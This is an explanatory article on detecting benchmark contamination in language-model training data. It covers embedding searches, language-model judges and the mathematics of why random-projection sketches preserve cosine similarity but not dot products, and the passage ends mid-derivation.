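# Random-projection sketches in benchmark contamination checks: why cosine similarity survives and dot products do not

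## Contamination, embeddings and random projection

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes items from a test later used to score the model, or texts that reveal those items. Some contamination checks search for such texts by looking for shared strings of words. Others use a trained model to turn every text into a vector (a list of numbers) and look for training texts whose vectors resemble that of a benchmark item. The vectors for a large corpus take up a lot of space. Random projection shortens them with little computation by multiplying each vector by the same matrix of random numbers and keeping only the much shorter result, called a sketch. Shortening introduces errors, and how much they matter depends on how the vectors are then compared.

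### Why contamination spoils a score

Developers use a benchmark score to estimate how well a model will answer questions it has not seen. If the questions were in its training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out, and the estimate comes out too high. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of evaluation data into training data, and distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. The definition in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items. Most of this material gets in by accident, when web scrapers copy a benchmark's own repository or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions with solutions. Developers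 can also add the items deliberately. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark soon spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes it difficult to keep the benchmark out of training data.

Contamination can inflate a benchmark score by a large amount. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models straight from pre-training) questions from 20 benchmarks and let each model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other items from the same tests, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, including the reference solutions. Its average over all the benchmarks was 85.17, the highest of the four. With every leaked item marked wrong, the average fell to 68.55,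 the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, because the model could perhaps have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but two of the other models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points under the same rule.

Reversals like this one may be unusual. An audit of 47 released models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination mostly raised their scores together, so the ranking seldom changed. A stable ranking helps someone choosing between two models, but not someone who wants to know whether a model has reached a given level of ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination as one reason for abandoning a widely used test of software engineering.

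The benchmark score doesn't always reveal contamination either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for the model Soofi S contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in English and machine-translated German. During training, the model's score on the subset GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced. Outsiders found the questions by examining the published dataset, a method Ravaut and colleagues call open-data detection, and the developers then withdrew the scores. When the training set is secret, outsiders can only study the model's behavior, and comparing vectors doesn't help them.

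### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

The GPQA questions in that dataset were reworded, so they are harder to find than exact copies. Suppose a benchmark contains this invented item: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How many minutes does the journey take?" The answer is 205. Four training texts might resemble it.

| Training text | Kind |
|---|---|
| A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How many minutes does the journey take? | Exact duplicate |
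| A train departs at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How long is the journey in minutes? | Near-duplicate |
| Mina plugged in her phone at 9:40 and unplugged it at 13:05. For how many minutes did it charge? | Semantic duplicate |
| A train leaves at 9:40 and covers 150 km at 60 km/h. At what time does it arrive? | Hard negative |

A near-duplicate repeats the benchmark item with small changes of wording or format. A semantic duplicate has the same task or solution in different words. The hard negative shares a train, a departure time and most of its vocabulary with the item, but someone who learned its answer would know nothing about the item's answer.

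String matching catches exact copies and little else. For GPT-3, for example, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that a benchmark item shared with the training data. The near-duplicate above shares a run of only seven words with the original, so this test would miss it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define semantic duplicates broadly. A training text counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the training problem is more general. In one real example from the paper, the test item comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the reference solution keeps a stack of the lists still to process. The training text does the same job with a function that calls itself, and the two programs share almost no lines.

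To test whether such texts really act as contamination, the same researchers trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on new stories that kept the logic of half the murder mysteries in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent, compared with 88 percent for exact copies. Training on texts that merely had similar vectors barely changed accuracy, and reworded logic puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, helped little or not at all. These results are a good reason for a check to look beyond near-duplicates without treating every similar text as a leak.

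### How a text becomes a vector

The simplest method is to count words. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, takes a language with only eight words: be, is, not, or, question, that, the, to. In that language, "to be or not to be" becomes the vector (2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2), with one coordinate for each word. Texts that use mostly the same words get similar vectors. English has some 171,000 words, so each vector would have that many coordinates, nearly all of them zero.

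Word counts would wrongly put the train item far from the phone item and close to the hard negative. Embeddings are meant to do better. An embedding is the vector that a trained model assigns to a text, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. Embeddings commonly have between a few hundred and a few thousand coordinates, none of which has a plain meaning like "number of times *the* occurs". They are computed from activations, the vectors of internal values that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a text. Many embedding models average the last layer's activations over the whole text.

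Contamination checks split long documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately. An embedding model has a limit on input length, and a single vector for a whole textbook would blend one leaked exercise with everything else in the book. Spiesberger and colleagues used chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors, and then used the full vectors to compare every benchmark item with every chunk. Their budget allowed only a 1 percent sample of the pre-training data.

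A sketch would have saved them storage and comparison work, but not those two days, because a full vector has to exist before it can be shortened. A vector of 4,000 coordinates at two bytes each takes up 8 kilobytes, several times as much as a paragraph of ordinary text.

### Norm, dot product and cosine

Comparing two vectors x and y, each with d coordinates, requires a measure of similarity. Three definitions are enough:

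- The norm is the length of a vector: ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²).
- The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_dy_d.
- The cosine, written ρ, is the dot product divided by both norms: ρ = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖).

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

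The vectors x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3) both have norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the angle between them is about 16 degrees. Multiplying y by 10 raises the dot product to 240 but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

| | x with y = (4, 3) | x with 10y = (40, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the second vector | 5 | 50 |
| Dot product | 24 | 240 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.96 |
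| Distance ‖x − y‖ or ‖x − 10y‖ | 1.41 | 45.2 |

Only the cosine is unchanged when a vector is multiplied by a positive number. With word counts, a page that prints the same sentence ten times has ten times the vector of a page that prints it once, but it is no more of a duplicate. A search that ranks texts by dot product will still favor long vectors. For example, the vector (0, 40) has a cosine of 0.8 with x, lower than y's, but its dot product with x is 160.

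### The Gaussian sketch

The standard way to draw the random matrix is the Gaussian sketch, which Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024) also use in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*. The matrix R has q rows and d columns, where q is much smaller than d, and its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/q. The sketch of a vector x is the product Rx, which has q coordinates. Every vector in the collection must be multiplied by the same R.

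Each coordinate of a sketch is a random mixture of all the coordinates of the original, and one coordinate alone gives a very poor estimate of a norm or dot product. Suppose q = 1 and the row drawn is (0.5, −1.2). Then x = (3, 4) becomes 0.5×3 − 1.2×4 = −3.3 and y = (4, 3) becomes −1.6. The squared norm of x falls from 25 to 10.89, and the dot product falls from 24 to 5.28. Other rows would give different estimates, some too high and some too low. With q rows, the variance of 1/q scales down each row's contribution so that the sum over all the rows is an average of q such estimates. Because the estimates are independent, their average tends to get closer to the true value as q grows.

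The university course notes *CS 506 Lecture* show that a sketch preserves the squared norm of any fixed vector x on average. Each coordinate of Rx is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal, with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/q. Its square therefore averages ‖x‖²/q, and the sum of all q squares, which is the squared norm of the sketch, averages ‖x‖². For ε below 1, the the probability that the sketch's squared norm differs from ‖x‖² by more than a fraction ε of ‖x‖² is at most 2e^(−qε²/8). With 1,000 rows, the probability of an error above 20 percent is at most about 1.3 percent.

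### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

The step from one vector to a whole collection is a result that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. In words: a linear map can take any finite set of vectors into a space of far fewer dimensions while it changes every distance between them by only a small percentage. In symbols, for N vectors, an error ε between 0 and 1, and a q of at least some constant times (log N)/ε², a Gaussian R satisfies, with high probability,

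(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Rx − Ry‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

for every pair x, y in the set at once.

The proof needs only the result for a single vector. Because R is linear, Rx − Ry equals R(x − y), so the distance between two sketches is the norm of the sketch of x − y. N vectors have N(N − 1)/2 pairwise differences, and the chance that the sketch distorts any of their norms too much is at most the sum of the individual chances. That sum grows roughly as N², but each term shrinks exponentially as q grows, so q needs to grow only with the logarithm of N and does not depend on the original dimension d.

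The lemma holds for any fixed set of vectors, meaning one chosen without looking at R. Since q is smaller than d, every R sends some nonzero vectors to zero, and two texts whose vectors differ by one of these would have identical sketches. A random R is very unlikely to do this to a fixed set. Under that condition, as Freksen notes, one can draw R before the data exists. An auditor who kept the matrix could sketch a corpus this year and compare it with a benchmark that comes out next year.

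The lemma is a statement about distances, and its error is a percentage of the distance in question. It gives no such percentage for dot products. What Freksen derives from it is weaker:

|Rx·Ry − x·y| ≤ ε‖x‖‖y‖.

The same bound appears in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), and the textbook *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) includes it in its definition of a Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform. The permitted error depends on the two vectors' norms but not on the size of their dot product. For example, the vector (−40, 30) is perpendicular to x = (3, 4), so their dot product is 0, but with ε = 0.1 the bound allows the sketched value to be off by 0.1×5×50 = 25. The dot product of x with y, its close match, is only 24. The guarantee therefore allows a long, unrelated vector to score higher than a near-duplicate.

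Tadić and colleagues, working with graphs rather than text, found that random projection preserved cosine similarity much more precisely than the dot product. This leaves the question of whether sketches can replace the full vectors when searching a training corpus for benchmark items. A handful of leaked items would still have to stand out from an enormous number of uncontaminated chunks, and the vectors come from a trained model, which may arrange them in awkward ways.

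## What embedding checks find and what they miss

Whether a sketch is accurate enough depends on how a contamination check uses the vectors. Developers who use them mostly do so to narrow millions of training texts down to a few dozen or a few hundred candidates for each benchmark item. They then use a language model to identify the duplicates among those candidates. The results of these checks show how close duplicates are to benchmark items, and how many harmless texts are just as close.

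### What word overlap leaves behind

Developers still usually check for contamination by comparing strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published reports on nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named works this way. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check for similar meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a recent example in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on its six open models. The team's software indexes every run of eight tokens in the benchmark items. When one of these runs appears in a training document, the software extends the match token by token and computes an overlap score that gives rare runs more weight than common ones. This score measures shared wording, not cosine similarity. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks,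 but it removed documents only when they scored 0.85 or higher against one of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results.

By the time of the report, the team had removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so the matches were mostly near-exact copies. According to the report, the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items. The question about Mina's phone, for example, shares no run of words longer than "at 9:40 and" with the train question. The team found no matches for GPQA Diamond, which makes close copies unlikely but is weak evidence against reworded questions like those in the data for Soofi S. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pre-training data are synthetic, and language models produced some of them by rewriting existing text, which can easily turn a copy into a paraphrase.

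Spiesberger and colleagues had found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, and they ran other developers' filters on them to see how many the filters would miss. These texts duplicate problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and CodeForces, a benchmark of programming competition problems.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
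| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison puts string matching at a slight disadvantage because the Olmo 3 developers had already filtered their data for word overlap, which may have removed many of the easy copies before the test began. But the filter had failed badly on one reinforcement learning dataset, where the cosine search found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles. A string comparison could also have found these copies, and the developers have since corrected the dataset.

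### Searching Olmo 3 by cosine

By 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues had shown that training on reworded test items raises scores on those items and that standard filters miss them. Spiesberger and colleagues searched much more text, comparing each benchmark item with about 350 million texts. These came from 1 percent samples of two pre-training datasets and from the whole of three post-training datasets, which developers use after pre-training to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The team embedded the texts with llama-embed-nemotron-8B, which then ranked second on a public leaderboard of embedding models.

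For each item in MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers found the top 0.1 percent of texts in each of the five datasets by cosine similarity, then took either the 100 closest or a random 100 of these. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each training text was a semantic duplicate of the benchmark item, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest texts in each dataset. For CodeForces, 75.9 percent of problems had a duplicate, or 77.5 percent according to the paper's appendix. In 63 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 43 percent of the MBPP duplicates, the problem was stated differently but used the same algorithm. One MBPP task, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training problem is to find the largest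 sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the MBPP task becomes a case of the training problem.

It is debatable whether that should count as contamination. The largest-sum problem is a textbook exercise, and other MBPP tasks include finding the even numbers in a list or calculating the volume of a sphere. Under this definition, almost any training data that taught programming would contain duplicates of such tasks. The 100 percent figure for MBPP therefore reflects how ordinary its tasks are as much as it reflects careless data collection. The CodeForces figure is more surprising, although the easier problems there were also more likely to have duplicates.

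In the random samples, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it reached 60 to 85 percent, with wide error margins because so few pairs are that similar. No cosine threshold cleanly separates duplicates from hard negatives. A filter that deleted everything above 0.8 would miss all the duplicates with lower cosines, and 15 to 40 percent of what it deleted would be hard negatives.

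The closest text is often not a duplicate either. It was one for 90 percent of MBPP tasks but only 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems. The other problems counted as contaminated had a duplicate ranked between second and hundredth, and the researchers expect that a longer list would turn up more.

The required length of the list depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether a benchmark item has leaked needs to find one duplicate, while a developer cleaning a training set needs to find all of them. About 40 percent of the texts in the top 0.1 percent for MBPP were duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP task. Taken at face value, that is 140,000 of the 350 million texts. Their appendix mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per task, probably because it counts only the pairs the judge read. If the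 larger figure is anywhere near right, a list of 100 texts is long enough to detect the leak but far too short to remove all the duplicates.

### How far to trust the judge

The same researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. The judge recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs in which the training text stated the same task as the benchmark item. But when the benchmark item was only a special case or a part of the training problem, it missed 30.4 percent of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates.

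Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because of the misses, but false flags could push the figures above the true rate. An item counts as contaminated if the judge flags even one of its candidates, and with 100 candidates small error rates add up. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of non-duplicates and its errors are independent, an item with 100 candidates, none of them duplicates, has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. At an error rate of 5 percent, the chance is above 99 percent.

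A 5 percent error rate hardly matters for MBPP, where 40 percent of the sampled pairs were flagged. The effect on CodeForces is less clear, because the hand-labeled sample had only 23 pairs of each kind, too few to rule out an error rate of 1 or 2 percent. The only false flags for CodeForces in that sample were on training problems that cover part of the benchmark problem. Gemini 3 Pro's second reading should have caught some of the false flags, but the true share could still be above 76 percent or somewhat below it.

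Running a large model on so many pairs also takes a lot of compute, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained smaller open models on the judge's labels. On 512 new CodeForces pairs, a quarter of them duplicates, the small model correctly flagged 107 of the 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 384 other pairs. They recommend filtering with models like this instead of relying on a cosine threshold.

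The cosine search is still needed because it gives the small model a list in which duplicates are fairly common. If only 1 pair in 100 were a duplicate, the same error rates would make nearly half of the small model's flags false, and duplicates are much rarer than that in an unfiltered corpus.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A check can delete harmless texts or miss duplicates. To test the effect of harmless texts, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicates with the highest cosines to benchmark items. On MBPP, accuracy went from 46.4 to 48.8 percent, a change smaller than its standard error. Training on duplicates of half the tasks raised accuracy to 55.1 percent on those tasks and to 53.6 percent on the other half. On ZebraLogic, training on the non-duplicates lowered accuracy from 36.9 to 22.9 percent.

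Similar texts also produced almost no gain on MuSR, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because no training text had a cosine much above 0.4 with any MuSR mystery, so the texts counted as similar were not very similar. The MBPP test is more relevant, but with standard errors of about 3.5 points it could have missed a small gain. Still, nothing in these results suggests that deleting hard negatives makes a benchmark score more accurate, and the developer loses usable training data by deleting them.

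Duplicates left in training data can raise scores even on benchmark questions that have no duplicates there. In another experiment, the researchers mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples, to match the rate of 4 in 10,000 that they had estimated from MBPP. On the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the mixture, three models trained on it scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data got worse in the later rounds of training, but the two Qwen models had gaps about as large without such a drop.

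That experiment also casts doubt on a common way to measure how contamination affects scores. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, a report on a small language model from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, combined word overlap with an embedding search to find leaked benchmark items. They then compared the model's scores with and without those items. The scores differed by less than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, so the team concluded that contamination had little effect.

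However, if training on duplicates of some items also raises scores on other items, the cleaned benchmark still gives an inflated score. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Olmo 3 scored 85.8 percent on the half of the mysteries it had trained on in rewritten form and 86.2 percent on the other half, so leaving out the contaminated half would have changed the score by 0.2 points.

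### NVIDIA's pipeline, step by step

NVIDIA used a more elaborate check for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It compared the post-training data with 30 benchmarks, as follows:

1. The software reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs throughout the dataset.
2. It cuts the sample and the benchmark question into windows of 512 bytes, or about 85 English words. Each window starts 256 bytes after the one before, so neighboring windows overlap by half.
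3. A small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns every window into a vector. The highest cosine between any window of the sample and any window of the question becomes the pair's semantic score.
4. The software also computes a word-overlap score, the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word runs that occur in the sample.
5. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top 2 on each separate score. A shortlisted pair goes to the judge only if its cosine is at least 0.75 or its word overlap at least 0.5.
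6. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and chooses a label. Four labels mean contamination (copy, paraphrase, leaked answer, leaked method) and two mean that the sample is harmless. The judge also rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give, and NVIDIA removes samples with a contamination label and a rating of 3 or 4.

Only the highest-scoring pair of windows counts, so a long sample with one leaked question still gets a high score.

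NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 percent of the data. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6 percent of the total. These percentages imply roughly 23 million samples and 30,000 questions, or about 700 billion possible pairs. The two scores narrowed these to a list short enough for an expensive judge, which found severe contamination in only about 3 percent of the listed pairs.

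The removed samples included Chinese translations of problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Some asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself. They shared almost no runs of words with the original problems but still revealed the answers.

The 6 percent is not directly comparable with the much higher 76 and 100 percent for Olmo 3, because the two checks counted different things. NVIDIA searched only post-training data, and its 30 benchmarks did not include MBPP or CodeForces. Its judge read at most a few dozen samples from each shortlist, while Spiesberger and colleagues had up to 500 texts read for each item. NVIDIA also counted a leaked method only if the judge rated the advantage as severe.

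### A test with planted duplicates

Nobody knows how many duplicates a real training set contains, so NVIDIA made its own duplicates to measure what the pipeline misses. It altered every question of GPQA Diamond and of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 13 ways and at four strengths. It then mixed the altered versions with unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

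Word overlap alone found 26.3 percent of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks. Cosine similarity alone, with a threshold of 0.85, found 61.2 percent. The judge found 87.5 percent, and on GPQA Diamond it found 79.1 percent. In 12,763 comparisons with questions from the other benchmarks, the judge raised one false alarm and the two scores raised none.

How much the three methods found between them depended on the alteration:

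| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Problem restated in more general terms | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the misses are hardly failures, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer reveal anything useful. In other respects, the test was probably easier than real data. A question from another benchmark in the same field covers a related subject but is rarely as close as the hard negative about the train. That may be why a threshold of 0.85 produced no false alarms here, while many pairs above 0.8 in the Olmo 3 data were not duplicates.

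The test also measured each method separately, whereas in the real pipeline the judge reads only what the two scores pass on to it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists this as a limitation, because a contaminated sample that misses the shortlist or falls below the gate always stays in the data. For example, it was almost always the judge that caught translations in the test, not the 0.85 cosine threshold. In real data, a translated question with little word overlap reaches the judge only if its cosine is at least 0.75.

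### Why thresholds don't transfer

The published thresholds vary a good deal, and so does what they achieve:

| Embedding model | Cosine threshold | Use and result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.75 | Gate before the judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.85 | Cosine alone in the same report; found 61.2% of altered Terminal-Bench tasks |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8B | 0.5 to 0.6 | Practical threshold suggested by Spiesberger and colleagues |
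| UniXcoder, a model for program code | 0.8 | Filter tested by Spiesberger and colleagues; removed 0.20% of MBPP duplicates |

A threshold of 0.8 thus removed almost nothing with UniXcoder, although with llama-embed-nemotron-8B most pairs above 0.8 were duplicates.

A cosine threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another. Training typically rewards a model for giving matching texts a higher cosine than texts that don't match, which fixes the order of the cosines but not their values. Suppose one model gives paraphrases cosines of about 0.6 and unrelated texts about 0.1, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.7. Both models separate the two groups well, but a threshold of 0.65 would miss the paraphrases with the first model and flag nearly everything with the second. Real models differ in this way, and some give high cosines even to unrelated texts.

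How a check splits the texts also affects which samples it flags. NVIDIA's score is the highest of many cosines, so a long sample has more chances to reach 0.75 than a short one. A check that used the same model with a single vector per text would need a different threshold.

An auditor can set a threshold by planting altered benchmark items, as NVIDIA did, and choosing a value that lets most of them through to the judge. Alternatively, the auditor can use a rank cutoff, such as the top 0.1 percent in the Olmo 3 search. A rank cutoff works with any embedding model, whatever range its cosines cover, but it always produces candidates, even when there are no duplicates. When the researchers read the closest matches for MuSR mysteries, they found no duplicates.

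### What a sketch would have to preserve

Neither Spiesberger and colleagues nor NVIDIA mentions random projection or any other way of shortening the vectors. The K2 Team did shorten vectors, in a search index it built to find source material for synthetic texts. *K2-Horizon* describes the index, which covers 4 billion passages and stores each 768-coordinate vector as a 16-byte code by replacing each piece of the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. The team could have used a similar index to look for paraphrased benchmark items, but its contamination scan relied on word overlap alone.

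NVIDIA had less need to save space. Its software embeds the benchmark questions once and then works through the training data in batches, so it can discard each training vector after comparing it with the questions. Short vectors are more useful to someone who wants to keep them to check the same corpus against future benchmarks.

For that purpose, a sketch only has to get the duplicates onto the judge's list. It doesn't have to tell a duplicate from a hard negative, which even full vectors can't do reliably. Suppose a paraphrase has a true cosine of 0.76 and a sketched cosine of 0.73. With a gate at 0.75, the judge will never read it. Lowering the gate to 0.70 would bring it back, along with every harmless text whose sketched cosine lies between 0.70 and 0.75. A ranked list has a similar problem. Among 350 million texts, even very rare errors could lift enough unrelated texts to push a duplicate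 out of the top 100. The remedy is again a longer list, which the auditor could shorten by recomputing the candidates' full vectors before the judge reads them.

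## Why sketched dot products fail when norms differ

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound allows an error of up to ε‖x‖‖y‖ in a sketched dot product, but finding the usual size of the error requires the variance. The variance shows that an unrelated vector with a large norm can often outscore a duplicate.

### Mean and variance

Each row of the random matrix R contributes one product to the sketched dot product. Let a be the dot product of the row with x, and b its dot product with y. Then Rx·Ry is the sum of ab over all q rows. The entries of a row are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/q, so three averages follow:

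- The average of a² is ‖x‖²/q.
- The average of b² is ‖y‖²/q.
- The average of ab is (x·y)/q. Multiplying out ab gives one term for every pair of entries in the row. Terms with two different entries average to zero, and each squared entry averages 1/q, which leaves (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)/q.

The sum over the q rows has an expected value of x·y, so the sketched dot product is unbiased. Over many draws of R, the errors above and below the true value would cancel out. But a search uses only one R, so the spread of the errors matters too.

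The variance of ab is the average of a²b² minus the square of the average of ab. Both a and b are normal with mean 0, and for such a pair the average of a²b² equals the average of a² times the average of b², plus twice the square of the average of ab. Subtracting that square once leaves (‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x·y)²)/q² for each row. The rows are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(Rx·Ry) = (‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x·y)²)/q.

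Tadić and colleagues derive the same formula in a different way and show that the errors are approximately normal when q is large. About two thirds of the errors are therefore smaller than one standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

For the vectors x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3), the variance is (625 + 576)/q. With one row, the standard deviation is about 35, so the estimate of 5.28 in the earlier example is within one standard deviation of the true value, 24. With 256 rows, the standard deviation falls to 2.2, but for x and the perpendicular vector (−40, 30) it is still 15.6 with the same number of rows. Two-coordinate vectors don't need a 256-row sketch in practice, but the formula doesn't contain the original dimension d, so vectors of 4,000 coordinates with the same norms and dot products would have the same standard deviations.

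The term ‖x‖²‖y‖² contributes to the variance for every pair, whatever the angle between the vectors. The term (x·y)² adds to it when the vectors point in similar or opposite directions, because a and b then tend to be large in the same rows, and a matrix that stretches x will also stretch y. This second term can at most double the variance, and does so when the two vectors lie on the same line. Li (2019), in *Sign-Full Random Projections*, finds this disappointing, because identical vectors ought to be the one pair whose similarity a sketch estimates exactly.

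### Noise between texts that share nothing

When the true dot product is zero, (x·y)² is zero but ‖x‖²‖y‖² remains. Tadić and colleagues give the example of x = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, …). With 2,000 coordinates, these could be the word counts of two texts that each contain 1,000 different words and share none. Each squared norm is 1,000, so at q = 100 the standard deviation is 1,000/√100 = 100. The sketch will typically give these texts a dot product between −100 and 100.

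The original dot product multiplies only matching coordinates. A sketch mixes all the coordinates of a text, so the product of two sketches also contains terms like x₁y₂, which pair one word from the first text with a different word from the second. Each of these terms is multiplied by a random factor with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√q, or 0.1 here. The example has 1,000 × 1,000 such pairs, and a million uncorrelated errors of about 0.1 add up to √1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100, the same figure as before.

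A different random matrix wouldn't help much. *Sampling Methods for Inner Product Sketching* (2023) lists the same standard guarantee for all the common linear sketches, an error proportional to the product of the norms. This includes CountSketch, which uses a matrix that is mostly zeros.

### When norms do harm

A sketch estimates cosine similarity equally well for long and short vectors. Dividing the sketched dot product by ‖x‖‖y‖ gives an estimate of the cosine ρ with variance (1 + ρ²)/q, which doesn't depend on the norms. At q = 256, the standard deviation is 0.063 for perpendicular vectors and 0.088 for parallel ones. Multiplying y by 20 multiplies both the true dot product and the error in its estimate by 20.

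The error as a percentage of the true dot product depends on ρ and q but not on the norms. At q = 256, the standard deviation of the error is 9 percent of the true value for ρ = 0.95, 14 percent for ρ = 0.5 and 63 percent for ρ = 0.1.

The harm comes from putting items with different norms into one ranking, or holding them to one threshold. Suppose a query x has a duplicate z in the corpus, with cosine ρ, and the corpus also contains an unrelated vector y, perpendicular to x. The true score of the duplicate is ρ‖x‖‖z‖. The true score of y is zero, but its sketched score has a standard deviation of ‖x‖‖y‖/√q. The noise is therefore larger than the duplicate's true score whenever

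‖y‖ > ρ√q ‖z‖.

For ρ = 0.95 and q = 256, an unrelated vector has to be 15.2 times as long as the duplicate before a one-standard-deviation error in its sketched dot product equals the duplicate's true dot product. This ratio doesn't depend on the query's norm, which scales both quantities equally. In a large corpus, an unrelated vector can outscore the duplicate at a much smaller ratio, because among a million unrelated vectors a few will have errors of four or five standard deviations.

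Short duplicates are at risk of being outranked by longer unrelated vectors, while long duplicates are fairly safe because their scores grow with their norms.

### A short duplicate against a long stranger

Take a sketch with q = 256 and a query of norm 1. The corpus contains a duplicate of norm 1 with ρ = 0.95 and an unrelated vector of norm 20 that is perpendicular to the query.

| | Duplicate | Unrelated vector |
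|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1 | 20 |
| True cosine | 0.95 | 0 |
| True dot product | 0.95 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the sketched dot product | 0.086 | 1.25 |

With full vectors, the duplicate scores much higher than the unrelated vector by either measure. With sketches, the unrelated vector needs an error of about +0.95 to outscore the duplicate, which is only 0.76 of the error's standard deviation. A normally distributed error exceeds that about 22 percent of the time. A threshold works no better. A check that flagged every text with a sketched dot product above 0.75 would catch the duplicate 99 percent of the time, but it would also flag the unrelated text 27 percent of the time.

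Tadić and colleagues prove an exact formula for such flips. Let w be the query, u the item with the higher true dot product and v the other item. Because R is linear, the difference between the two sketched scores equals Rw·R(u − v). The order flips when this one number comes out negative although w·(u − v) is positive. If c is the cosine of the angle between w and u − v, then

P(flip) = P(T > c√q / √(1 − c²)),

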